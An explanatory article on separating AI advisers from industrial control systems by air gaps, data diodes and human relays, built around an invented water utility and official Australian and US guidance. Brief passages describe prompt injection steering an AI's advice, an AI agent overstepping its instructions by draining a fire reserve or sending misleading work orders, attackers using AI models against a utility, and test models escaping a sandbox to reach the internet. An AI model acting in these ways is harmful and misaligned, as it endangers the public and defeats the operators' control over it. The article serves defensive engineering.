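# Hardware separation and human-mediated interfaces between AI systems and physical control systems

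## What is separated from what, and why

In AI, hardware separation means arranging equipment so that a system that advises on a physical process has no electronic path to control it. A person reads the advice, decides what to do and works the controls. Some engineers, regulators and armed forces want this arrangement wherever AI advises on weapons or on critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. Their methods range from leaving a cable unplugged to installing a safety device that can stop a machine regardless of its main computer's commands. How much each method can achieve depends on where it is placed between the first measurement and the machine that carries out the physical action.

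### From sensor to machine

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. The basic unit of these systems is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which does the physical work. The sensor registers the resulting change in the process and the loop repeats, within milliseconds in some plants and within minutes in others.

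A hypothetical water utility keeps a storage tank on a hill, six metres deep, from which water runs down to the town. A sensor on the tank floor measures the water level. Two pumps in the valley fill the tank, and a controller, a small industrial computer, starts them when the level falls to three metres and stops them when it reaches five. An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen, where she can change those two settings or switch the pumps herself. The utility has now bought an AI system that uses the level readings, the weather forecast and the price of electricity to predict how much water the town will draw and recommend start and stop levels for the next day. If the advice is good, the pumps run while electricity is cheap and the tank neither overflows nor runs low.

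An AI decision-support system gives people predictions or recommendations, and its designers do not intend it to issue commands itself. Here, the AI receives data from the sensor and presents its output to the operator. Her commands then go from her screen through the controller to the pumps. This path, by which a command reaches a machine, is the control channel. If the AI's screen is not connected to the controller, the operator has to retype the two figures. She then acts as a human relay, a person who reads information from one system and enters or speaks it into another.

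The operator works one level above the fast control loop, where set points change a few times a day. The utility's controller switches the pumps without her. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some processes, which may make automatic controllers necessary. Placing a person between two systems in this way is not new. NIST describes monitoring systems with no direct connection from sensors to actuators. In its example, a sensor reports that a server room is too hot, and someone in the control centre turns on the spare air conditioner.

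### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often sort a plant's equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks it by distance from the physical process, from Level 0 (sensors and pumps) to Level 5 (business networks). The model also underlies the main official document on AI in such plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US National Security Agency announced on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its advice is not legally binding. Under its four principles, operators should understand AI, weigh whether a given use in operational technology (OT) is worth the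 risk, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of AI at each Purdue level, some established and some only potential. The table shows them alongside the water utility.

| Level | Equipment | In the water utility | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pumps | Source of data for training models |
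| 1 | Local controllers | Pump controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, with operator screens | Operator's screen | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, with databases of past measurements | Record of tank levels and pump hours | Predictive models that forecast maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
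| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, e-mail | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of OT data together with IT data |

The utility's adviser belongs at Level 3. Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast a quantity or flag an anomaly, typically work at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which write text in response to a prompt, typically work at Levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the plant. The agencies also give examples of AI agents, software that can start actions on its own, at those upper levels. These placements describe common practice and don't rule out others. At Level 1, a model may already run inside the controller, which puts it in the control channel.

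The agencies are firmer on language models. Because these models can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, the agencies judge that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT, where safety means preventing injury and physical damage. This still allows a language model to summarise maintenance logs. It may also allow a predictive model to recommend pump levels, although the words "such as" leave unclear which other kinds of AI are covered. For control in general, the agencies ask operators only to "limit", not ban, active control by AI without a human in the loop.

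NIST also recommends that firewalls permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that Level 4 equipment cannot communicate directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0. A language model in the utility's office would then be unable to connect directly to the pump controller, provided that the firewalls work as intended.

### Grades of separation

The weakest barrier is a rule in software, which engineers call logical separation. For example, the AI and the pump controller may share network switches, with a setting that keeps their traffic apart, or the AI may have an account that can read tank levels but not change set points. The wires can still carry a command from the AI to the controller, so a careless update or an intruder with an administrator's password can remove the barrier. ASD's ACSC (2026), in advice on isolating operational technology (OT) developed with international partners, calls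 such controls "minimally effective" for separating vital networks from others but accepts them as an interim measure.

A filtered gateway is a device that all traffic between two networks must pass through. It is usually a firewall, which allows only the connections its rules permit. NIST describes firewalls as very flexible and as typically the primary protection for OT devices. That flexibility is also a risk, because a gateway that accepts any correctly formatted set point from the AI will accept one with a wrong value unless someone has also set limits on the values. A cross-domain solution is a stricter gateway that inspects and filters what passes between networks with different levels of trust.

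A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. It can send tank-level readings from the control network to the AI, but no command can return through it. NIST gives the example of a data diode between Levels 2 and 3, which may protect the controllers and pumps from an attack at a higher level. ASD's ACSC ranks data diodes and cross-domain solutions above standard gateways, provided the operator designs, configures and maintains them properly.

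The strongest separation is an air gap, meaning no connection at all. ASD's ACSC requires more than unplugging a cable. Under its guidance, physically separate networks share no active equipment, which rules out shared switches, routers, repeaters and computers. Isolation also requires being able to disconnect a system from all others and keep it running. For example, the utility might cut the cable to its office and then discover that the controllers had been getting the time of day from an office server. ASD's ACSC rates physical isolation as the most effective protection, but it also lists drawbacks, including manual work, late software updates and a reliance on removable media, which can carry malicious code across the gap.

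That ranking concerns intruders and the spread of an attack, and it does not apply to bad advice. If the AI recommends a disastrous stop level and the operator types it in, the pumps respond the same way whether she read the figure on a networked screen or on paper.

### Away from the controls, or away from the world

"Separation" can mean a boundary between the AI and the controls, or one between the AI and the outside world (the internet, the vendor and public data feeds). People who discuss separation do not always say which they mean.

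Suppose the utility rents its AI from a company that hosts it in a distant data centre, and sends tank levels out over a one-way link. The AI cannot operate the pumps, but it is still exposed to anyone who can break into the data centre or tamper with the weather feed. The readings are also now held off site, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that gathering operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect. If the AI instead runs on a server inside the control room with no internet connection, and writes its set points straight to the controller, outsiders have a much harder time reaching it, but nothing stops its mistakes from reaching the pumps.

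Some products can make it harder for a utility to draw both boundaries. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise buyers to ask whether the vendor can operate on the premises and under what conditions the operator can turn off the AI features. They also favour designs that push data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network.

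### Three dangers

The simplest danger is that the AI is wrong. Among the possible causes, CISA and ASD's ACSC list poor sensor data, hallucination and model drift, which is the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. For example, a dairy opens in the utility's town and draws a lot of water at night. The model has never seen this pattern, so it recommends letting the tank fall too far before the pumps start. Cutting the connection stops the error from reaching the controller directly, but it can still get there through the operator. She would notice that a start level of fifty metres is absurd, but two and a half metres would look plausible. The agencies urge caution with AI that acts directly on control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring a person to enter each change slows this down and gives them a chance to object, though whether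 people do object is an empirical question.

The next danger is an attacker, who could exploit the AI in two ways. The first is to steer its advice, either by corrupting its data or by prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model treats as an instruction. For example, a false forecast of cool weather could lead the utility's AI to recommend keeping the tank low on the hottest day of the year. As with honest error, separation stops the AI from acting on the controls directly, but the operator may still follow its bad advice. The second is to use the AI's network connection as a way into the plant. Cutting that connection fully prevents this, though an intruder could still enter through any other link.

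Those other links matter a great deal in the water sector. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least twelve US states. Many of the devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and sat on networks with no internal barriers. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports that groups linked to Iran are suspected. An earlier case in Muleshoe, Texas, closely resembles that of the invented utility. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password of a vendor-run control screen there, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a personal newsletter that cites the US Treasury on this point. Removing an AI adviser's connection would not protect a utility from an attack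 through such a screen.

Attackers now use AI too. According to *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, a security company that helped investigate, an unknown intruder used commercial AI models in January 2026 against the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. Working from the office network, one model identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target, although nobody had explicitly told it to look for operational technology (OT). WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary for the water sector, repeats this point. The attempt on the gateway failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had entered the control network. Dragos sells defences for such networks and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the conclusion is modest. The AI made familiar techniques faster, so a forgotten connection between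 office and plant has become easier to find.

The remaining danger is that the AI acts outside its instructions. Suppose the utility replaces its forecasting model with an agent and tells it to reduce the electricity bill. If the agent can access the controls, it might run down the reserve that the fire brigade counts on, because keeping water in the tank uses power. CISA and ASD's ACSC say little about this danger. Their table of ten AI risks, which they do not claim is complete, does not include it, though they do want vendors to disclose any indication that an AI can take inappropriate action. Disconnecting the agent from the controls prevents it from operating them directly, whatever it computes, which no instruction in its prompt can guarantee. The agent can still act indirectly, by presenting a risky setting as a routine one or, if it can use the office e-mail, by sending a maintenance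 crew a work order to open a valve.

A workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides the risks into only two categories, failures or vulnerabilities of AI that operators have installed and malicious use of AI against those operators. The finer division above is more useful for judging separation. Removing the AI's link completely eliminates only one of the risks described, that an attacker will use the link as a way in.

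### The case for connecting AI to the controls

There are good reasons to connect operational technology (OT) to other networks. NIST observes that OT systems traditionally had no links to external networks, but that organisations have been connecting them to business networks and the cloud because they need to be more agile and cut costs. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* describes real-time analytics, predictive maintenance, and remote monitoring and administration as significant operational benefits. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that, according to the NSA, organisations hope AI will improve efficiency, resilience and mission effectiveness.

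CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate the hoped-for efficiency gains with a fictional example in which an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner aims for 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. These targets illustrate what a buyer might want, but they aren't evidence of what buyers get. Meeting them also wouldn't require a control channel. A system that predicts a worn bearing has to receive data from the plant, but it doesn't have to send anything back, because a mechanic makes the repair. Much of the efficiency argument rests on similar uses, and it supports connecting the AI to the sensors.

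The argument from speed does need the control channel. When a process changes within seconds, a person who has to read the AI's advice, consider it and type in a command will act too late. The utility's tank takes hours to fill, so having an operator enter two numbers a day sacrifices almost nothing, but an electricity grid needs faster responses. Yet CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that AI systems may themselves miss the strict timing requirements of OT, in which case a conventional controller has to handle the fast responses anyway.

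Staffing is the hardest argument to answer. In MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026), Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, puts the technical staff of a small water utility at one to three people, each covering several jobs. Hammer claims, without giving a source, that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six. A utility of that size may have nobody to retype the AI's figures overnight, so a rule requiring this could force it to hire. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene. They note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting threats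 ever since, and they warn that reversing course later could be prohibitively expensive.

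## Air gaps in critical infrastructure

A utility that wants to separate its AI from its pumps has to decide which connections to cut and find out what else depends on them. The fullest official instructions come from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence and cyber security agency that runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC). ASD's *CI Fortify*, published in 2025, calls for operators of critical infrastructure (CI) to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while still delivering their service, and to rebuild those systems completely if an attacker damages them. Its technical companion, *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*, published in July 2026, breaks isolation into six steps.

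Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at ASD, confirms in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that isolation here means a full air gap. Operators would create it in an emergency, and she calls it "probably the last measure of resilience". In normal operation the plant stays connected, with well-prepared points where operators can disconnect it. Neither document discusses AI, but an AI adviser, like any other system, would end up on one side of the air gap or the other.

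### The six steps at the water utility

The operator begins by listing its vital systems, the smallest set of equipment and networks that can deliver the service. For the invented water utility, these are the level sensor, the pump controller, the two pumps, the operator's screen and whatever carries the level reading from the hill to the valley. The list leaves out billing. It also leaves out the AI adviser, as long as the pumps can still run on the old settings of three and five metres. The utility may therefore lose the AI's advice on the day it disconnects, and somebody will have to choose the settings without it.

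Next, the operator identifies its critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and sets a delivery target based on their needs. A water utility might find that the hospital, the fire brigade and basic household use require two million of the five million litres the town usually uses each day. Planners can then work out how much of the plant has to keep running.

In the third step, the operator sorts equipment into zones whose members are equally critical and equally exposed to attack. The pump controller and the level sensor share a zone. The database of past readings, which office staff also consult, goes into a less trusted zone. The AI server gets its own zone because it receives a weather forecast from the internet.

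The fourth step is to map every connection to the vital systems, because a link missing from the map is likely to stay connected when the operator isolates them. ASD wants the map to include links to the office, the internet, cloud services and other utilities, and vendors' remote logins, even those kept for emergencies. It should also mark where vital data crosses somebody else's network, such as a mobile or satellite service. For each link, the operator records who owns it, what information it carries and how long the plant could do without it. The water utility's map might show the feed of tank levels to the AI, the pump maker's remote login, the hourly volumes sent to billing and a mobile modem on the hill.

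The fifth step is to build the separation and the points of isolation, and the sixth is to write and test a plan for disconnecting. These two steps take most of the money and effort.

### Separation without isolation

ASD treats physical separation as a prerequisite for isolation but distinguishes the two, because an organisation can buy separate equipment and still be unable to run its plant without outside systems. A water utility, for example, might buy new switches and cables for its pumps, leave a single guarded link to the office, and consider the job done. When it unplugs that link, the pump operator can't log in to her screen, because an office server checks her password.

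The guide therefore lists the services that plants tend to borrow from office networks. The right-hand column below applies them to the water utility.

| Borrowed service | What it does | What might happen after disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks passwords and permissions | The operator cannot log in |
| Time | Keeps the clocks of controllers and computers in step | Pump schedules drift and event records no longer line up |
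| Storage and shared servers | Hold data and run several systems on one machine | The operator's screen fails because its software ran on an office server |
| Backup | Keeps copies of software and settings | Staff cannot restore a broken controller |
| Names, addresses and certificates | Let devices find and authenticate each other | Devices stop connecting after a restart or when a certificate expires |

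ASD's remedy is to build local versions of these services inside the control network. This duplication explains much of the cost, since the utility has to run a second, small set of IT equipment for two pumps. ASD also requires that nobody can control the plant's backup batteries and generators from a less critical network.

Distance makes this harder, because the utility may not own a cable to the tank on the hill. If an operator has its own lines, ASD suggests reserving particular optical fibres, or particular wavelengths of light within a fibre, for vital systems. If it rents capacity from a telephone company, ASD says to treat that service as potentially hostile and to encrypt the data on a dedicated device at each end. Encryption can keep an outsider from reading or altering the tank-level data, but it doesn't prevent outages. On 8 July 2026, according to iTnews, a nationwide failure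 at the Australian carrier Telstra interrupted calls and data for millions of users and stopped regional trains in Victoria. A utility that depends on a mobile link needs a plan for such an outage, which could be as simple as sending someone to the tank with a radio.

### Why a virtual network is not enough

Many operators save money by using virtual local area networks (VLANs), the most common form of logical separation. Office computers and pump controllers plug into the same switches, which label each packet of data and deliver it only to machines in the matching group.

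A VLAN boundary consists entirely of settings, so ASD rates it "minimally effective". Under ASD's rule, VLANs may divide systems of equal trust but should not be the barrier between networks of different trust. An operator that has nothing better yet should configure each switch by hand, so that one change does not spread automatically, and should manage the switches only from the most trusted zone. Newer products that configure a whole network from one console make large networks easier to run, but ASD does not consider their assurance equivalent to that of separate equipment.

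In July 2026, OpenAI's test models escaped a testing environment and reached the internet (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The executive Eric Vaughan points out in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* that a software setting, rather than an unplugged cable, had been keeping them offline.

### Disconnecting in stages

An operator that can only choose between fully connected and fully cut off will put off the cut for too long, or make it too early and lose services it needed. ASD proposes a graduated plan, and illustrates it with a fictitious electricity transmission company that goes through five stages:

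1. People working from home lose their access to the control systems.
2. People on the company's own premises lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts every link between its office networks and its control networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to the control systems of other companies.
5. It isolates its control environment and vital systems completely.

The operator decides in advance what will trigger each stage and ties the triggers to its incident response plan. At the water utility, the pump engineer who checks the tank from home would lose her login at the first stage. An AI adviser in a vendor's data centre would stop receiving tank levels at the third stage. An adviser that runs on a server inside the control network could continue through the fourth stage, and into the fifth if the utility lists it as a vital system.

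ASD wants operators to periodically test the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only one may miss a shared dependency. If the utility isolated its pump controller and level sensor on different days, it might never discover that both get their clock time from the office. Operators should also keep a printed copy of the plan, in case carrying it out disconnects the server that stores their documents.

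After the links are cut, a technician may reconnect something to solve an urgent problem, or an old configuration may still offer a path. ASD recommends inspecting routing tables, the lists that network devices use to decide where to send data, on both sides of the gap. Staff can also set devices to log any change to those lists. Monitoring tools should watch traffic at key points, regularly try to connect across the gap in both directions, and alert staff if an attempt succeeds. The same checks would catch an AI server inside the plant that had regained a connection to its vendor.

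### Three months offline

Most companies could survive a short disconnection without changing much. Hutchison told iTnews that an operator might manage for a week or two without its billing system, but that three months would have an impact. ASD chose three months partly to make companies confront this, and partly to give them time to plan further if a crisis lasts longer. The US agency CISA has a programme of the same name. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the programme asks operators to prepare for weeks or months of isolation, assuming that they cannot trust their telephone companies, internet providers or vendors and that attackers already have a foothold in the control network.

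The most immediate drawback of isolation is the extra labour. ASD warns that isolation "will break" business processes, and that staff will probably have to do by hand whatever used to cross the boundary automatically. At the water utility, someone copies the pumped volumes onto paper for the billing office and chooses the pump settings each day. This is hard with a technical staff as small as those Stupak described, and outside help may not be available either. In the technical guide, ASD points out that operators would compete with each other for vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals in a crisis, and advises them to agree on priority support beforehand.

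Isolated systems also miss software updates that fix security flaws. Few attackers can exploit those flaws remotely while the plant is disconnected, so the risk is greatest on the day it reconnects with three months of publicly known flaws still unpatched.

Outsiders, including the specialists a plant pays to watch for intruders, can see less of the plant if it is isolated. Poor visibility in general is associated with slower responses to attacks. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their control networks detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Robert Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and companies that pay for it probably also take better care of their networks in other ways, which would account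 for some of the difference. An air gap removes only the outside observers, so a plant can still monitor itself if it has staff to look at the results.

Once a system is isolated, removable media such as USB drives become the only way to bring in a patch or take out a record. Operators commonly scan each drive for malicious code on a separate machine first, a practice known as sheep dipping, but ASD notes that the scanning machine may also stop receiving updates during isolation. It would then miss the newest malicious code. Moving software to disconnected systems takes enough effort that some companies specialise in it, including the startup Defense Unicorns, mentioned in TechTarget's *Lines blur between enterprise SecOps and cyberdefense*.

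ASD is not a regulator, so it does not oblige operators to bear these costs. Hutchison acknowledges that they will have to invest, possibly in redesigned networks. According to iTnews, she said that Australia's Department of Home Affairs would decide what, if anything, becomes mandatory.

### AI inside the isolated network

The utility might prefer to install its AI on a control room server, within the vital zone, so that the advice continues however long the disconnection lasts. The air gap then protects the AI from outsiders but also cuts off most of what keeps the AI accurate.

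Behind an air gap, the adviser has only the tank levels unless somebody carries in the weather forecast and electricity prices every morning. Without that data, its recommendations will probably get worse, even without an attack. A model that uses only data from machines in the plant, for example to spot a failing bearing from its vibration, loses much less.

Updates to the model arrive on removable media like everything else. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. The scanning machine can search that file for known malicious code, but only a trial can show whether the new version gives worse advice than the old one. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend trying AI systems on test equipment first where possible, and updating and validating models regularly. The utility could run both versions on a hundred days of old records, compare their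 forecasts with what the town actually drew, and install the new version only if it does better. It should also keep the old file. ASD asks operators to hold offline, tested copies of the software and settings for all vital systems, and these should include any model that has become part of such a system.

A model's accuracy can also drift, and behind an air gap the plant's own staff have to check for this because the vendor cannot monitor the model remotely. For a demand forecast, the operator can record each day's forecast and the actual demand, then average the errors over the last two weeks. Suppose the average error was 4 per cent when the utility accepted the model. If it rises to 9 per cent after a new dairy opens, the model needs retraining on recent data, and the pumps can return to their fixed settings until that is done.

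This check works because the correct answer is known within a day. A model that predicts pump failures a month ahead may run for a year without a failure to test its predictions against. If it predicts no failures in that time, operators can't tell whether the pump is healthy or the model has drifted. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

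Equipment whose built-in AI relies on the internet poses a different problem. Suppose the utility needs a new motor drive for a pump, and the available model predicts faults by sending vibration readings to the maker's cloud. The agencies advise buyers to ask about on-site operation and an off switch, write the AI features into the contract, and find out where the vendor hosts its models. If the vendor is vague about hosting, the product may have outside connections that the buyer doesn't know about. The utility can also test the drive before accepting it by unplugging the network cable. If the fault predictions stop but the pump keeps running, the utility can use the drive offline and inspect the bearings as it did before. If the pump stops, the drive is unsuitable for a vital system.

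Lee arrives at much the same test out of a commercial concern. He expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what would happen to a plant if a vendor's application or data became unavailable overnight, which a utility will already know if it has rehearsed isolation.

### An offline AI at a nuclear plant

Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant, runs an AI system on site. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), received eight Nvidia H100 processors there at the end of 2024. They run Neutron Enterprise, a document-search tool from the local startup Atomic Canyon. PG&E and the startup said they were installing it without cloud access so that sensitive documents would not leave the site. PG&E estimated that its staff spent about 15,000 hours a year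 searching records and procedures.

PG&E introduced the tool gradually. The first users could search only public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Atomic Canyon had downloaded about 53 million pages of these documents. PG&E planned to add internal documents and summaries later. By February 2026 the tool had been in regular use for about six months, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). Richard McWhorter, a consultant to that committee, said that people at the plant still made the decisions and checked the tool's information. He saw no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review PG&E's plans for AI frequently.

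The boundary at Diablo Canyon separates the AI from the outside world, and its stated purpose is to keep documents in. "Without cloud access" is a looser condition than an air gap, because a server with no cloud access can still share a network with other computers. By PG&E's account, the tool is kept away from the reactor because its job is to find and summarise documents. If a summary is wrong, the worker can still read the original procedure, and if a search fails, staff can return to the old databases and paper files. The water utility's adviser has a harder task, because the operator has no original document against which to check a pump setting.

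The AI's role at the plant may grow. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society told The Markup that she didn't trust generative AI there to stay confined to one kind of task. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, opposes letting AI run a nuclear plant "right now" and expects that to remain so for a very long time, but he plans to add other low-risk activities one by one. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced an assistant for plants across North America, with a troubleshooting function in development that will guide users through technical questions. Such an assistant comes closer than a search engine to advising on equipment, and it could repeat the same mistake at many plants.

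### Whether real air gaps exist

ASD ranks physical isolation above every other protection, but Benjamin Bachmann, who directs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, thinks hardly anyone has it. In Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths*, he calls the air gap "the unicorn of industrial security" and says it usually lasts until someone opens a cabinet and finds a forgotten mobile modem. This is one practitioner's impression, though he has had the chance to see industrial sites through Bilfinger's work in refineries, chemical plants and energy facilities.

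The available figures don't settle how common his experience is, because they count attacks and careless configurations rather than plants whose owners wrongly believed their systems were isolated. During the July 2026 campaign against water systems, attackers hit more than thirty community water and sewage services in Minnesota alone, according to Blaze Media's *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026), an opinion article. Some places lost pressure or flooded, and at least one facility went offline. Hammer cites a US government count of at least 75 compromised controllers of a single make in an earlier campaign, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. He also reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found violations of basic cybersecurity requirements at over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023.

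None of this shows that air gaps fail, since an owner who connects a controller to a mobile modem may never have claimed to have an air gap. The closest evidence for Bachmann's point comes from a different field, election systems. Vaughan cites a CISA report which, according to Computertrends, found that the air gap was often only assumed and that assessors gained full control of networks within hours or days.

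Bachmann's more serious objection is that if a security team's plan for an intrusion requires halting production, an attacker can stop the plant just by triggering the plan. He wants engineers and security staff to agree beforehand on which zones to isolate, under what conditions and at what cost per hour, and he wants a plant that can run safely at partial capacity while staff clean up the rest. To detect intruders, he relies on passive monitoring of the control network, where unusual traffic stands out because the same devices exchange the same messages at the same intervals for years.

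Much of this is compatible with ASD's guide, which also sets triggers in advance, starts with the least disruptive cuts and requires the service to continue. The two would disagree about the last stage, because ASD insists that total isolation must remain the goal of any graduated plan, while Bachmann concentrates on making smaller cuts practical. ASD does accept that operators that depend on the internet or have widely scattered sites may not be able to isolate every site completely, and it tells them to strengthen the boundary instead. On the evidence, Bachmann is probably right that an owner should not believe in an air gap until somebody has searched for a modem. That supports ASD's call for a map and repeated tests, but it doesn't show that a plant cannot disconnect when it has to. Ukrainian engineers had to improvise when they isolated substations by hand during the 2015 and 2016 attacks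 on their grid, iTnews reports.

Disconnection also comes too late to keep out an intruder who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security vendor Xage, says in Infosecurity Magazine that attackers often arrive through trusted connections or stolen passwords well before any crisis. His company sells controls for the inside of the network, but ASD evidently shares the concern. Its second goal, being able to rebuild vital systems from clean copies, is meant for attacks that begin before isolation or lie dormant until after it.

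Vaughan takes the most radical position. In his autumn 2026 keynote, he argued that engineers already know how to limit what AI models can reach, while making the models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline. Defenders used to be protected by the weeks it took a skilled person to find one badly configured machine, but he believes AI has ended this. He would therefore remove from the public internet every system whose takeover could endanger lives on a large scale. His list covers power grids, water and sewage, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, national payment settlement and weapons command. These systems would communicate over private lines, and data would leave only through one-way hardware. As a precedent, he says the NRC requires nuclear plants to separate reactor safety systems from outside communication with a data diode or an air gap.

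He anticipates several objections. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran, got into a disconnected facility, and he concedes that isolation won't stop an intelligence service with an agent inside. He still sees value in isolation because it means an attack once again requires a person, a plan and physical presence. He answers the complaint that isolation is inconvenient by citing the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, which interrupted fuel supplies although, on his account, the attackers had compromised the billing system and left the pipeline's controls alone. He concludes that isolation should cover the systems that could cause physical harm, not necessarily every system.

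The same case also weakens his argument, because Colonial's fuel stopped even though its controls were intact. A boundary around the dangerous equipment does not by itself keep a service running. The company also has to be able to deliver without its office systems, which ASD's three months are supposed to ensure. He answers the objection about cost by saying that power companies own so much unused fibre along their routes that they rent it out, but this does not help a small water utility that relies on a mobile contract to connect to a tank on a hill.

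Vaughan's second rule is that nobody should install AI inside the isolated network, whether as a controller, an operator or an agent with access to the valves. The rule addresses a real limit of air gaps, which offer no protection from a system that the owner brings in. The market is moving toward such installations. Vaughan mentions vendors that offer AI agents for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure, and Lee says that early adopters are already putting AI into their control loops, with some exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Vaughan cites official advice to push data out to a separate AI system, but the agencies do not go as far as he does. His ban would rule out even the small models in local controllers that CISA and ASD's ACSC list among their examples.

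The ban has little effect on an AI that only advises. Vaughan would let a model read a plant's data through a one-way link, provided it could not write anything back. The water utility could keep its AI adviser on those terms, and the operator would still enter two numbers a day.

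## One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, would let the utility's AI read tank levels continuously while leaving no electronic path from the AI to the pumps. Nobody would have to carry the readings across an air gap. But the hardware blocks everything in the return direction, including the routine replies that most network software needs.

### Inside the device

In its common optical form, a diode has a light source on one side, a light detector on the other and a single glass fibre between them. It leaves out the second fibre, source and detector that an ordinary fibre connection usually has for traffic in the opposite direction. At the water utility, a box on the control network sends tank readings through the fibre as flashes of light, and a box on the AI's side turns the flashes back into data. Because the AI's box has no light source and the control network's box has no detector,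 even an intruder with full control of the AI server could not send any data to the pump controller along this fibre.

A data diode differs from a firewall mainly in that its limit lies in the hardware. Anyone with an administrator's password can change a firewall's rules, but the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, points out that nobody can reprogram a diode to carry data both ways.

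A simpler method predates digital networks. The level sensor can drive an electric current that rises and falls with the water, and a meter on the AI's side can measure it. The wire carries one quantity and no messages. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, lists analogue interfaces among one-way techniques for getting data out of a plant's operational equipment. Analogue interfaces suit a single tank better than a site with thousands of measurements.

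### Why ordinary protocols fail

Much network software relies on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which needs traffic in both directions. Before the utility's database can send a reading, it must complete a handshake with the AI server: the database sends a request to connect, the server replies, and the database confirms that the reply arrived. The server then acknowledges the data it receives, and the database resends anything unacknowledged. With a diode in between, the request reaches the AI server but the reply can't get back. The database tries a few more times, then stops without having sent any readings.

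Many industrial devices report a value only when another machine requests it. If the AI server sends the request, the data diode blocks it, so the device does not send the value.

In *CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can harm a plant's operation, for example by dropping handshakes. Suppose a contractor puts the utility's diode between the level sensor and the pump controller instead of between the control network and the AI. The controller's requests no longer reach the sensor. If the controller's programmer didn't plan for this, the controller may keep using the last level it received, leave the pumps running and flood the hillside without any attack. The agency tells operators to get expert advice before using diodes or cross-domain solutions. A small utility would probably have to pay for that advice.

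The usual solution is to put a proxy, a computer that stands in for the absent partner, on each side of the diode. At the water utility, this would work as follows:

1. The sending proxy, on the control network, asks the database for the latest readings and completes all the handshakes that the database expects.
2. It gives each reading a serial number and a checksum, which is a short figure calculated from the contents, and transmits it without waiting for a reply.
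3. The receiving proxy, on the AI's side, recalculates each checksum, discards damaged readings and looks for gaps in the serial numbers.
4. It stores the good readings in a copy of the database, which the AI can query as often as it likes.

The control network receives no confirmation that its data has arrived. If the receiving proxy breaks down, the sending proxy keeps transmitting. Engineers therefore often add a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals, so that staff on the AI's side can raise an alarm when it stops. They have to do this by telephoning the control room, because the link can't carry messages back.

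### Lost readings

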